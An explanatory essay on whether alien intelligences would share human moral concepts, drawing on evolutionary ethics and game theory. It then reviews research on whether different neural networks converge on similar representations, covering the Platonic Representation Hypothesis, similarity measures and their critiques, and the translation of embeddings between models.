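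Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, describes how Darwin's contemporaries reacted to his example of the bees. The writer Frances Cobbe objected that Darwin had reduced morality to a local prejudice that better-informed people on Mars would smile at. Darwin replied that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of their community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, since some human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls. Lillehammer points out that this was awkward for Darwin, because if the good of the community justifies what the bees do, it seems to justify infanticide too, wherever infanticide benefits the community.

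Darwin also didn't make clear whether the bee-people had grown up in a hive or evolved in one. People with our inherited feelings might come to hate the killings, as Sidgwick expected. Creatures whose ancestors had lived in hives for millions of years might feel about sparing a brother the way we feel about abandoning a baby. Aliens would have their own evolutionary history, so they would be more like these creatures than like humans with a strange upbringing.

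### Is rape wrong on Andromeda?

The philosopher Michael Ruse asked a version of this question in the title of his 1985 essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" According to the theory of morality he was developing at the time, the answer depends on how Andromedans evolved.

Ruse (1984), in *Evolution and Morality*, describes two ways natural selection can favour helping others. In kin selection, a tendency to help relatives spreads because relatives often carry the same genes. In reciprocal altruism, helping benefits the helper, who is likely to get help in return. Humans could have evolved to work out the likely return each time, but this would be slow. Ruse (1986), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, gives the example of a child in the path of a bus, who would be dead before anyone finished the calculation. Ants avoid the problem by cooperating through fixed instincts, but they can't adapt when circumstances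 change. Humans instead have moral feelings. We help because it seems right, and Ruse thinks this works only because we believe that right and wrong are more than our own wishes, a belief he calls a collective illusion.

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Ruse and Edward O. Wilson, a biologist who studied ants, trace these feelings to inherited biases in how human minds develop. Their main example is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together before about age six rarely feel attracted to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as on Israeli kibbutzim. The children of siblings are more likely to be ill or die young, so natural selection favoured this lack of attraction. Societies then turned it into a moral rule, often without knowing anything about heredity.

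A species with a different past would have different biases. Ruse and Wilson imagine intelligent aliens who consider it highly moral to commit incest, kill their parents and eat one another's faeces. Termites do eat one another's faeces, to replace the digestive microbes they lose whenever they moult. Ruse and Wilson conclude that no moral principles exist apart from the nature of a particular species, and that we could not translate one species' moral code into another's.

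The claim about translation goes too far. Darwin stated the bee-people's duty in a few words, and we can understand it without feeling it. Ruse and Wilson also suggest that philosophers value fairness because of reciprocal altruism, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. An aversion to incest is useful only to creatures that reproduce sexually and suffer from inbreeding. But reciprocal altruism could evolve wherever creatures meet repeatedly and can help each other without losing much, so fairness may depend much less on the accidents of human history than the incest taboo does.

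### Could there be only one moral system?

The historian of science Robert Richards agrees that morality evolved but thinks Ruse and Wilson's aliens are impossible. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, he argues that we can't coherently conceive of a moral system fundamentally different from ours.

In *Justification Through Biological Faith*, an earlier reply to critics, Richards compares morality to a language. Its syntax is an evolved urge to protect and promote the community's welfare, and its semantics are a culture's beliefs about who belongs to the community and what is good for it. An Inca priest who sacrificed a young woman for the sake of the community therefore acted on the same moral urge as we do, but with different beliefs. If people stopped caring about others and adopted "if it feels good, do it" as their highest principle, Richards would call them moral in name only.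 He compares them to people who reason that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and therefore it has rained, which we would call a mistake rather than a different logic.

By this standard, Darwin's bee-people share our morality. They kill their brothers for the good of the hive, and they may be right about what the hive needs. Richards can deny that there are several moral systems only because his one system can accommodate both fratricide and human sacrifice. It also lets each culture decide who belongs to the community, so aliens could share our moral system completely and still feel no obligation to humans.

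A species whose cooperation evolved differently is a harder case for Richards. He supposes that concern for the community spread because tribes of helpful people did better than other tribes. Some aliens might instead have evolved through reciprocal altruism alone. They would have a powerful urge to repay whatever they receive and feel terrible guilt over unpaid debts, but have no feeling for the community as such. If an old stranger who had never helped any of them collapsed in the road, their rule would let them walk past, even if the stranger belonged to their community and Richards's rule therefore required them to help. Such aliens seem conceivable. Richards could refuse to call their rule a morality, but then his claim that there is only one moral system would be true by definition.

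One of his arguments for altruism raises the same difficulty. It assumes that a creature ought to act according to its fundamental nature, so humans ought to be altruistic because evolution made them that way. But by the same rule, aliens that evolution had made scrupulous about debts ought to pay what they owe and not help the stranger in the road.

### Why honesty can pay

Evolution might still lead different species to similar rules if they faced similar problems. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, has a standard example called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two aliens trade by leaving items for each other at an agreed place. Each can be honest and leave valuable goods, or cheat and leave worthless ones. The table gives one trader's gain.

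| | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Trader is honest** | 3 | 0 |
| **Trader cheats** | 5 | 1 |

Each trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. If the two meet only once and care only about these gains, both will cheat and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had been honest.

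Now suppose they keep trading and never know which exchange will be the last. If they knew, they would both cheat in the last one, so they would have no reason to be honest in the one before, and so on back to the first. Each trader is honest until the other cheats, and then always cheats. This threat keeps them honest only if they care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next exchange is worth compared with the same gain now. It is low for a trader who is impatient or may never see the other again.

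A trader who stays honest gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A trader who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later exchange:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.2, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. The threat is also believable, because once each trader expects the other to cheat, being honest would bring 0 instead of 1.

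This calculation applies to any creatures, human or not, that can recognise one another, remember who cheated and expect to meet again. Dunér thought that advanced technology needs many individuals to cooperate, so creatures that build radio telescopes probably meet these conditions.

Immanuel Kant thought that morality necessarily arises when rational beings deal with one another. On this view, creatures who simply hated each other could not have a society. Ruse replies that they might cooperate warily, because each would know how the others felt and want to avoid their anger. They might even grant one another liberty, but only out of self-interest.

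The trading game suggests that Ruse is right about moderate hatred. Suppose each trader counts every unit the other gains as half a unit lost. Mutual honesty is then worth 1.5 to each of them, mutual cheating is worth 0.5, and cheating an honest partner is still worth 5. Honesty can survive only if δ is at least about 0.78. If each counts the other's gain as a full unit lost, mutual honesty and mutual cheating are both worth 0, and honesty doesn't pay however patient the traders are. As the Kantian expects, two traders who hated each other that much couldn't cooperate.

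Even where Ruse's haters succeed, they follow their rules without feeling obliged to. Ruse thinks the same would be true of a species with superbrains that could instantly calculate the gains and losses from every action. So we have more reason to expect aliens to have rules about honesty than to feel guilty when they break them.

### Too many stable arrangements

The trading game has other stable outcomes besides honesty. If both traders always cheat, neither can do better by being honest alone. A trader who always cheats is sure of getting at least 1 each time. According to the folk theorem, any pair of average gains that the two traders can produce between them can be stable, provided that both get more than 1 and care enough about the future.

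Some of these arrangements look very unfair. Suppose the traders alternate between exchanges in which both are honest and exchanges in which the first cheats and the second is honest. The first trader averages 4 and the second 1.5. If either departs from the arrangement, both cheat forever. With a δ of 0.9, the second trader does better by keeping to the arrangement. Even at the best moment to cheat, cheating brings a total of 14, while keeping to the arrangement brings about 15.8. A society could run on such terms for centuries, and its members might come to think of them as just.

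Larger groups have even more possible norms. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else" in a large group. If people punish anyone who goes out without a hat, and anyone who fails to punish that person, they may all keep wearing hats even though nobody benefits. Nearly every species that cooperates may therefore have norms, but those norms could be very different.

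Some arrangements are still more likely than others. Permanent retaliation is a poor policy for creatures that make mistakes, because a single lost delivery would end the trade for ever. They would benefit from some way to apologise and start again. Groups with wasteful rules may also lose out to groups with better ones. But this competition favours groups that produce more, largely regardless of how they share it. The unfair arrangement above, for example, produces 5.5 per exchange, slightly less than the 6 that two honest traders produce.

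### Would a superior bee agree with us?

Sidgwick expected his superior bee to reach a milder morality by thinking. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar hope in *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit was a moral realist, meaning he believed that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. He predicted that people would largely agree about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

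Parfit's most persuasive examples concern pain. In an earlier book, *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and he could have said the same about an alien who had it. He also accepted that deep disagreement under ideal conditions would count against his view. If a civilisation had thought about ethics for a million years and still considered fratricide a duty, a defender of Parfit would have to explain what had gone wrong.

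*A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (Street, 2006) gives a reason to expect such disagreements. Street criticises realists who believe in evaluative truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced our attitudes, so these realists need to explain how that influence is related to the truths. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we had ended up with the right values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. Realists can instead say that our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to look after their children had more surviving children, whether or not they were right.

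Street's argument seems much less damaging to arithmetic than to morality. Suppose two lions go into a cave, two more follow, and three come out. Someone who can add and subtract stays away, which is useful because there really is a lion left in the cave. Ruse suggests that natural selection favoured our ancestors' aversion to incest in much the same way as their belief that 2 + 2 = 4. But we can explain why the aversion was useful by pointing out that incest can lead to sick children, without saying whether it is wrong. This is a good reason to expect aliens to agree with us more about arithmetic than about morality.

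Realists have several replies. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, yet few people think that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This reply is less helpful for predicting what aliens will think, because mistaken moral beliefs could greatly help a creature survive, while bad standards of evidence tend to get it killed.

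The philosopher David Copp replies by connecting moral truths to human social life. As *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument* explains, Copp thinks these truths apply to the whole human race, and that our social context has helped make our moral judgements fairly accurate. If moral truths depend on what societies need, it is no coincidence that our evolved social feelings often match them. But a society of bee-people would have different needs, so Copp may successfully defend moral truth without giving us much reason to think aliens share it. Sterelny and Fraser, in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, take a position between realism and the view that all moral claims are mistaken. They think the best candidates for moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support it, and aliens could discover some of those.

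Realists can also point to moral beliefs that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured. Some philosophers hold that we owe as much to an unknown child in another country as to our own. Ruse doubts that most people sincerely believe this, because he expects feelings of obligation to favour relatives. Yet some people give large sums to strangers on other continents. Peter Singer, who argues for such giving, thinks reason can lead us beyond our evolved sympathies. If so, reasoning could also change a bee's moral beliefs. But she might become more impartial without becoming milder, concluding that all hives matter equally and that workers everywhere ought to kill their brothers.

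Street has made it harder to expect aliens to find the same moral truths independently, though she hasn't shown that there are none. Agony is probably the best exception. A creature that didn't mind a sensation at all could hardly be in agony, so any creature that can feel agony has some reason to avoid its own, though it won't necessarily care about anyone else's.

### When is it a different subject?

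Parfit's prediction applies only to those who use the same normative concepts. If an alien called fratricide "right" in its own language, would it be disagreeing with us or talking about something else?

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted a thought experiment from Putnam. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, with lakes full of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water". When they say that water isn't H₂O, they aren't contradicting us, because their word refers to a different substance.

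Some moral realists think that "right" gets its meaning much as "water" does, by referring to whatever property of actions causes us to praise them. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains how Horgan and Timmons tested this idea. Suppose that people on Earth praise an action because it produces the most happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth are much like us, but they praise an action because it respects certain duties, whatever the consequences. A human says that it is right to break a promise if this makes people happier overall, and a Twin Earther says that it is wrong. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things and would not really disagree, but most people feel that the two do disagree.

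*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers consider this objection fatal to the theories it applies to. Others reply that the story leaves out too much or that our intuitions about it are unreliable. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's criticism.

If Horgan and Timmons are right, we should recognise an alien morality by whether the aliens use it to decide how to act, even against their own wishes, and to praise and blame one another. By this test, the bee-people really disagree with us about killing brothers. Ruse's haters don't disagree with us when they keep their agreements out of fear, because those rules are only prudential. But Ruse also imagines that they feel obliged to hate, and we would disagree with them about that.

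Termite-people who thought they had a duty to eat faeces might have no moral disagreement with us. Ruse considers the argument that they would be applying a principle we share, such as a duty to stay alive, to bodies with different needs. Similarly, we don't usually think a doctor has two moralities because she prescribes insulin to one patient and not to another.

The test gives a less certain answer about a stranger species. Suppose some aliens feel deep guilt whenever they walk past an odd number of stones, and shun anyone who does so on purpose. They don't think doing so harms anyone or offends a god. They treat the rule as we treat moral rules, but it has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, so Richards wouldn't count it as moral. Our concept of morality may not settle this case, just as Waismann thought our concept of a cat doesn't settle what to call a gigantic one. In practice, we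 could try to persuade the bee-people that the hive would survive without the killings, but we could do little about the stone-counters' rule except learn it and try not to offend them.

### From reciprocity to sanctity

Another intelligence is much more likely to have some moral notions than others. Reciprocity is the most likely, because the trading game gives almost any creatures that meet repeatedly a reason to return favours and punish cheats. Atiyah's solitary jellyfish wouldn't need it. The members of a hive might not need it either if they were so closely related that they had almost no conflicting interests.

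Some rule against harm is nearly as likely, because creatures that freely wounded their partners would soon lose them. But such a rule need only protect partners, and it could exclude even close family, as it does the bee-people's brothers. Creatures that could quickly regrow a limb might also consider cutting one off less serious than we do.

Promises are useful when one party has to act long before the other, as in any engineering project that takes years, so they are fairly likely among builders of radio telescopes. Freudenthal assumed something similar when he staged promises in his lessons. But creatures could also secure an agreement by exchanging hostages or leaving a deposit, without anyone feeling bound by their word.

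Minsky argued that every problem-solver has to manage limited materials, and individuals who compete for the same materials need some way to settle who gets them. Many animals have one. When two male speckled wood butterflies dispute a patch of sunlight, the one that was there first usually wins. A nonhuman intelligence is therefore quite likely to have a basic idea of property, but it may not share our views about what individuals can own. Humans have disagreed about whether land, inventions and other people can be property, and members of a species that stored all its food in common might own almost nothing individually.

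Any species that shares things will probably have some idea of a fair share, and its members may be angry when they get less. But the folk theorem gives no reason to expect equal shares. The American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or sick. Humans can easily imagine having been born into another position. Creatures that hatched as workers or queens, with different bodies and abilities, might find the question pointless.

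We have less reason to expect aliens to share our concept of dignity, the idea that each individual has a worth that others may not trade away. Kant thought that every rational being has dignity, so if he was right, sufficiently thoughtful aliens should recognise it. But the idea makes most sense for creatures like us, who have separate lives and can't be replaced. Aliens that regularly merged and divided might not be able to say how many individuals were present, let alone what each was worth. Even humans, who do live separate lives, kept slaves for thousands of years, often without guilt.

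Sanctity is the least likely to be shared. Many human societies treat certain foods, places or acts as pure or polluting, whether or not they hurt anyone. An outsider might learn to apply these rules correctly but would be unlikely to arrive at them alone. Disgust, which helps protect us from infection, probably did much to shape them, and what is dangerous to eat or touch depends on the body. Aliens may well find some things defiling too, but the termite-people might feel that way about food that nobody had eaten before.

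## Do different neural networks come to represent things in the same way?

Researchers can compare two neural networks directly, but nobody can compare human concepts with an alien's. The networks that learned clock arithmetic or planetary orbits were small, and each did a single task. Since 2024, researchers have debated whether, as they improve, much larger networks that learn from photographs or text come to represent the world in the same way.

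### Comparing numbers that don't match

A vision network might turn a photograph of an apple into a list of 1,024 numbers, while a language model turns the word "apple" into a list of 4,096. Comparing the lists number by number is pointless because they have different lengths and, since training starts from random weights, the same information can end up anywhere in them. The two networks' representations are like two maps of a country, one with north at the top and the other turned sideways and at a different scale. Every town has different coordinates on the two maps, but towns that are close together on one are close together on the other.

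Researchers therefore treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions and compare the relations between points. If a language model puts "apple" close to "orange", they can check whether a vision network puts a picture of an apple close to a picture of an orange. To do this at scale, they need paired data, such as photographs with captions.

We compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score by listing each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, finding the share that appear on both lists, and averaging these shares over all the items. Suppose we have pictures and captions of five things, and *k* is 2. The table lists the closer neighbour first.

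| Item | Neighbours in the vision network | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | tennis ball, orange | orange, tennis ball | 1 |
| Orange | tennis ball, apple | apple, tennis ball | 1 |
| Tennis ball | orange, apple | dog, fox | 0 |
| Dog | fox, tennis ball | tennis ball, fox | 1 |
| Fox | dog, orange | dog, tennis ball | 0.5 |

The vision network puts the tennis ball with the fruit because all three are round, and the language model puts it with the dog because people write about dogs chasing balls. The score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5)/5, or 0.7.

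Even two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average in this example. Each item has four possible neighbours and each list names two of them, so a neighbour on one list has a 2 in 4 chance of being on the other. In general the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. For 1,024 items with ten neighbours each, it is less than 0.01.

Other measures are global, meaning they use every pair of items, however far apart. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts with a table for each network of the similarities between every pair of items. It then subtracts averages, so that a network doesn't score well just for treating everything as alike, and checks whether the two tables have high and low numbers in the same places. Two tables that differ only in scale score 1. CKA would include the distance between the apple and the fox, which the neighbour score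 ignores.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will come to represent the reality behind both.

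The team first compared 78 vision networks that differed in design, training data and training task. They showed every network the same photographs of places and measured how similar the networks' representations were. Networks that did well on a standard set of vision tests represented the photographs in closely similar ways, while the weaker networks varied more.

They then compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those in the vision networks. Better vision networks also matched the language models more closely. Language models that matched the vision networks more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. CLIP, a family of vision networks trained on pictures and captions together, matched the language models most closely.

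The best score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both networks. This is about sixteen times the chance score but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap below 1 was due to noise or to a real difference between the networks.

They also carried out a small study of colour. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred close together in photographs, and compared this with how often they would do so by chance:

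log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

Suppose one colour makes up 10 per cent of the pixels and another 5 per cent. By chance they would make up 0.5 per cent of neighbouring pairs. If the real figure is 2 per cent, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and the formula gives log 4, or about 1.4. When the team arranged colours so that those with high values were close together, the result resembled a standard chart of which colours look similar to people. Abdou and colleagues had found in 2021 that language models arranged the names of colours in roughly the same way. This is striking because those models had learned only from text, though the people who wrote the text had seen colours.

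Huh and colleagues named several limits to their hypothesis. Networks can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this limit, longer and more detailed captions gave higher scores. The team also doubted that a network with one narrow job, such as predicting protein shapes, would have much in common with one that drives a car. They pointed out, too, that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

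### How unrelated networks can look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Large networks tend to get higher similarity scores with each other than small ones do, even if they have nothing in common.

One reason is their width, the number of numbers in each representation. Suppose two networks produce pure noise for the same 1,024 items. Any number from the first network will still be slightly correlated with any number from the second by accident, just as two people's dice rolls may happen to rise and fall together for a while. CKA adds up the squares of all these accidents. If the networks have widths *d*₁ and *d*₂, the expected total is

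*d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1)

CKA then divides by a similar total for each network compared with itself. Two noise networks score about 0.09 with 100 numbers per item and about 0.5 with 1,000. In the comparison of vision and language, the widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times it, so this effect could have been large.

The other reason is depth. Nobody knows which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers allow 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance will usually be higher than the highest of 50.

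Depth can also inflate the neighbour score, but width does not, because the score's chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), depends only on the number of neighbours (*k*) and items (*n*).

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that a photograph of a bridge might go with a sentence about a frog. Any similarity that remains must be accidental. They searched all the pairs of layers again for the highest score, and repeated the whole procedure with many different shuffles. This gave them a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

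(score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. If a neighbour score is 0.16 and its threshold is 0.02, the corrected score is 0.14. If a CKA score is 0.6 but its threshold is 0.55, the corrected score is only 0.11. When the team tried the method on random data, the corrected scores stayed at zero whatever the width or depth.

They then applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between a language model's CKA score and its ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

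A further test counted only close neighbours but took their distances into account. It found no similarity beyond chance. Gröger and colleagues concluded that as networks become more capable, they increasingly place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances, and that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement converges. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two networks with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but networks with the same neighbours can still differ in their overall arrangement.

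### Does the agreement stop at close neighbours?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why CKA showed less convergence.

To separate them, the team needed a measure that covered the whole collection but ignored distances. They used a spanning tree, which connects all the items with the least total length. To build one, they start with the shortest link between any two items, then add the next shortest, and so on, skipping any link between items that are already connected. A tree for *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that the two networks' trees have in common.

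In the five-item example, the vision network's tree could link the tennis ball to the orange and the apple, the dog to the fox, and the fox to the orange. The language model's tree could link the apple to the orange, the orange to the tennis ball, the tennis ball to the dog, and the dog to the fox. The trees share two of their four links (orange to tennis ball and dog to fox), so the score is 0.5.

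In the same kind of shuffling test, each of the same 204 pairs of networks shared more links than chance would explain, and larger networks generally shared a greater proportion of their links. The tree score closely tracked the neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

The team then required distances to match as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that shrank as the two networks' distances for it diverged, and they made this penalty harsher in steps. If the distances differed by 10 per cent, the weight was 0.91 on the mildest setting, 0.39 on the next and almost zero on the one after. On the mildest setting, the neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its value and the tree score 83 per cent. Two steps later, both kept less than 6 per cent. A harsher test is bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the advantage of larger networks also faded,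 both locally and globally. The local and global scores differed clearly only on the harshest settings, where fewer of the global scores were better than chance.

The two papers agree on most of the facts. Both find that vision networks and language models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but match much less well on the distances between items. You and colleagues don't dispute that the trend in CKA mostly disappears after correction. The papers disagree about what this means. Gröger and colleagues took it as a sign that convergence is local, while You and colleagues argue that large-scale relations also converge and only distances don't.

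You and colleagues are right that a low CKA score can't show that large-scale relations differ. But their tree depends heavily on local relations. It always includes the link from each item to its closest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to anything. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and at least 512 of them are of this kind. We should therefore expect the tree score to follow the neighbour score. Comparing only the long links that join distant groups would give better evidence of large-scale agreement. The team also say that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

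### How close is a close neighbour?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned the other half of the Aristotelian claim, that the shared neighbours are local. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The neighbours of a red sports car might include a bus and a motorcycle because there are no other cars. Two networks can easily share neighbours like these.

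The team added more pictures and captions, so that each item had closer neighbours. The score comparing a vision network with a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With so many items, a picture's nearest neighbours in the vision network might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model might be captions about the same model of car. Two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall wasn't simply a result of using more items.

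When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the score for vision and language stayed steady. They concluded that the networks agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Gröger and colleagues had counted ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so on this reading the agreement they called local was actually coarse.

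This seems the best account of the results so far, though the captions also matter. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a top score of 0.143 between a recent vision network and a recent language model on Wikipedia captions, which are short and often say little about the picture. With clear captions that people had written to describe the pictures, scores rose above 0.3, higher than the scores between the picture and text halves of CLIP, which had been trained to match each other. So the 0.16 in the original paper partly reflects poor captions. Even two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, scored only about 0.5, well short of 1.

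Captions may also explain a disagreement over whether the trend has continued. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on Wikipedia captions. They found that recent models did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning but had not become more similar to vision models as the older trend predicted. Herbst and colleagues also found a fairly weak correlation with Wikipedia captions, 0.46 between similarity and scores on a test of general knowledge. But the correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions, and still 0.59 after they cut those captions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant relationship between similarity and scores on a mathematics test, perhaps because training on images teaches a network little about algebra.

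Better captions reduce the difference between vision and language networks but don't remove it. Koepke and colleagues tried descriptions of up to 500 words and found that the gains in similarity levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words, when the networks were still much less similar than two networks of the same kind.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange items similarly enough, it should be possible to match each item in one to its counterpart in the other from the arrangement alone. In the same way, someone could match the towns on two unlabelled maps of the same country by comparing the pattern they form.

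In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between different networks' text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and other programs use to find passages with similar meanings. Lists from different networks are normally incompatible. Researchers can learn to translate between them from examples of the same sentence represented by both networks, but this team had only one network's lists for a million passages and another's for a million different passages.

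They trained a translator to meet three main requirements. A second program should be unable to tell translated lists from genuine ones. Translating a list into the other space and back should return the original. And passages that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards. When they dropped any one of these requirements, the translator got almost nothing right.

To test the translator, they translated the list for a new passage and looked for the closest match among 8,192 genuine lists from the other network. For networks built on different underlying models, the closest match was the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed once in 8,192 tries. The translator also worked on most tweets, although it was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers. Its success rate ranged from 1 to 60 per cent on medical records, and from almost zero to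 72 per cent when translating to or from CLIP. Training was unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that a much simpler method works at least as well. It sorts each network's lists into 20 groups of similar passages, which might correspond to topics such as sport or law. It then matches the groups across networks by comparing how similar each group is to the others in its own network. If sport is close to health but far from law in one network, it should be in the other. Finally, it finds the rotation that best lines up the matched groups, and refines it. This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with days on specialised hardware for the earlier method. It got between 96 and 100 per cent of passages right, though one pair of networks occasionally gave results of around 90 per cent.

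These successes are compatible with the finding that distances don't match, even though a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. They involve two networks that both process text, while Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues compared pictures or videos with text. A rotation can also work when the match is only approximate. In Dar's experiments, the translated lists pointed only roughly in the right direction, which was enough to pick out one passage among thousands.

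In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each of 1,456 words, the change to a language model's representation that would most increase its chance of producing that word. They then used a version of CKA that corrects for chance to compare how these changes were arranged in different families of models. The average score was 0.78 in the later layers, and 0.002 when they shuffled the words. So a global measure such as CKA can show strong agreement between language models even after correcting for chance.

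Models trained separately on different languages can also develop similar representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models each trained on a single language. Their representations of translated sentences lined up, more closely for related languages and larger models. When the researchers rotated an English model's representation of a question about a capital city and put it into a German model, the German model usually gave the answer to the English question. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends translation without paired examples to recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at pictures. Rotations could translate one person's representations into another's, at least for pictures like those in the study.

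All these translations relied on similar material on both sides. Dar split one collection of questions in half, so both networks received the same mix of topics. An alien archive would probably contain a very different mix, and its groups might have no counterparts in ours.

### Do shared neighbours mean shared concepts?

If two networks put the same things close together, a grouping that is easy to pick out in one will often be easy to pick out in the other. Shared neighbours are therefore evidence of shared concepts, but two networks can have similar neighbours without sharing a particular concept, or share the concept even though their neighbours differ.

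Two networks can share a concept and still have a very low neighbour score. Suppose each represents 1,000 substances and keeps the 500 poisons far enough from the rest that a probe can separate the two groups perfectly. If one network arranges the substances within each group by chemical structure, and the other arranges them in an unrelated way, their expected score with ten neighbours is 10/499, or about 0.02. The low scores that Koepke and colleagues found in large collections are therefore compatible with many shared concepts.

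Two networks can also give each item the same neighbours and still have different concepts, because a list of neighbours doesn't show where a group ends. Both might put coyotes between dogs and wolves, but one might treat them as dogs and the other as wolves. And like the minds that think in terms of green and grue, two networks might match on every picture in a collection and differ on the next one.

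The scores are also averages, so they don't show which concepts the networks share. Two networks could represent animals and buildings in similar ways and everything else differently. The comparisons of vision and language can provide little evidence about concepts such as *promise* or *fairness*, which are hard to photograph.

Researchers can learn more by looking at how the rest of a network uses a representation, as Landau and Keren recommend. Murphy and Brostow did roughly this. They used 1,446 words to find a rotation that maps the representations of a language model that had only processed text onto those of a model that answers questions about pictures. The words "elephant" and "dog" were not among the 1,446. They subtracted the language model's representation of "dog" from its representation of "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the second model's representation of a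 photograph of a dog. When asked what was in the picture, the second model now answered "elephant".

The second model had learned from pictures and text together, which might explain why this worked. So the researchers tried the same thing with networks that had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Adding a rotated word usually raised the matching class's score above almost all the others, including for classes the researchers hadn't used to find the rotation. These networks had learned nothing from human writing, but people had chosen the classes and labelled the photographs.

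## Do neural networks agree because of the world or because of human data?

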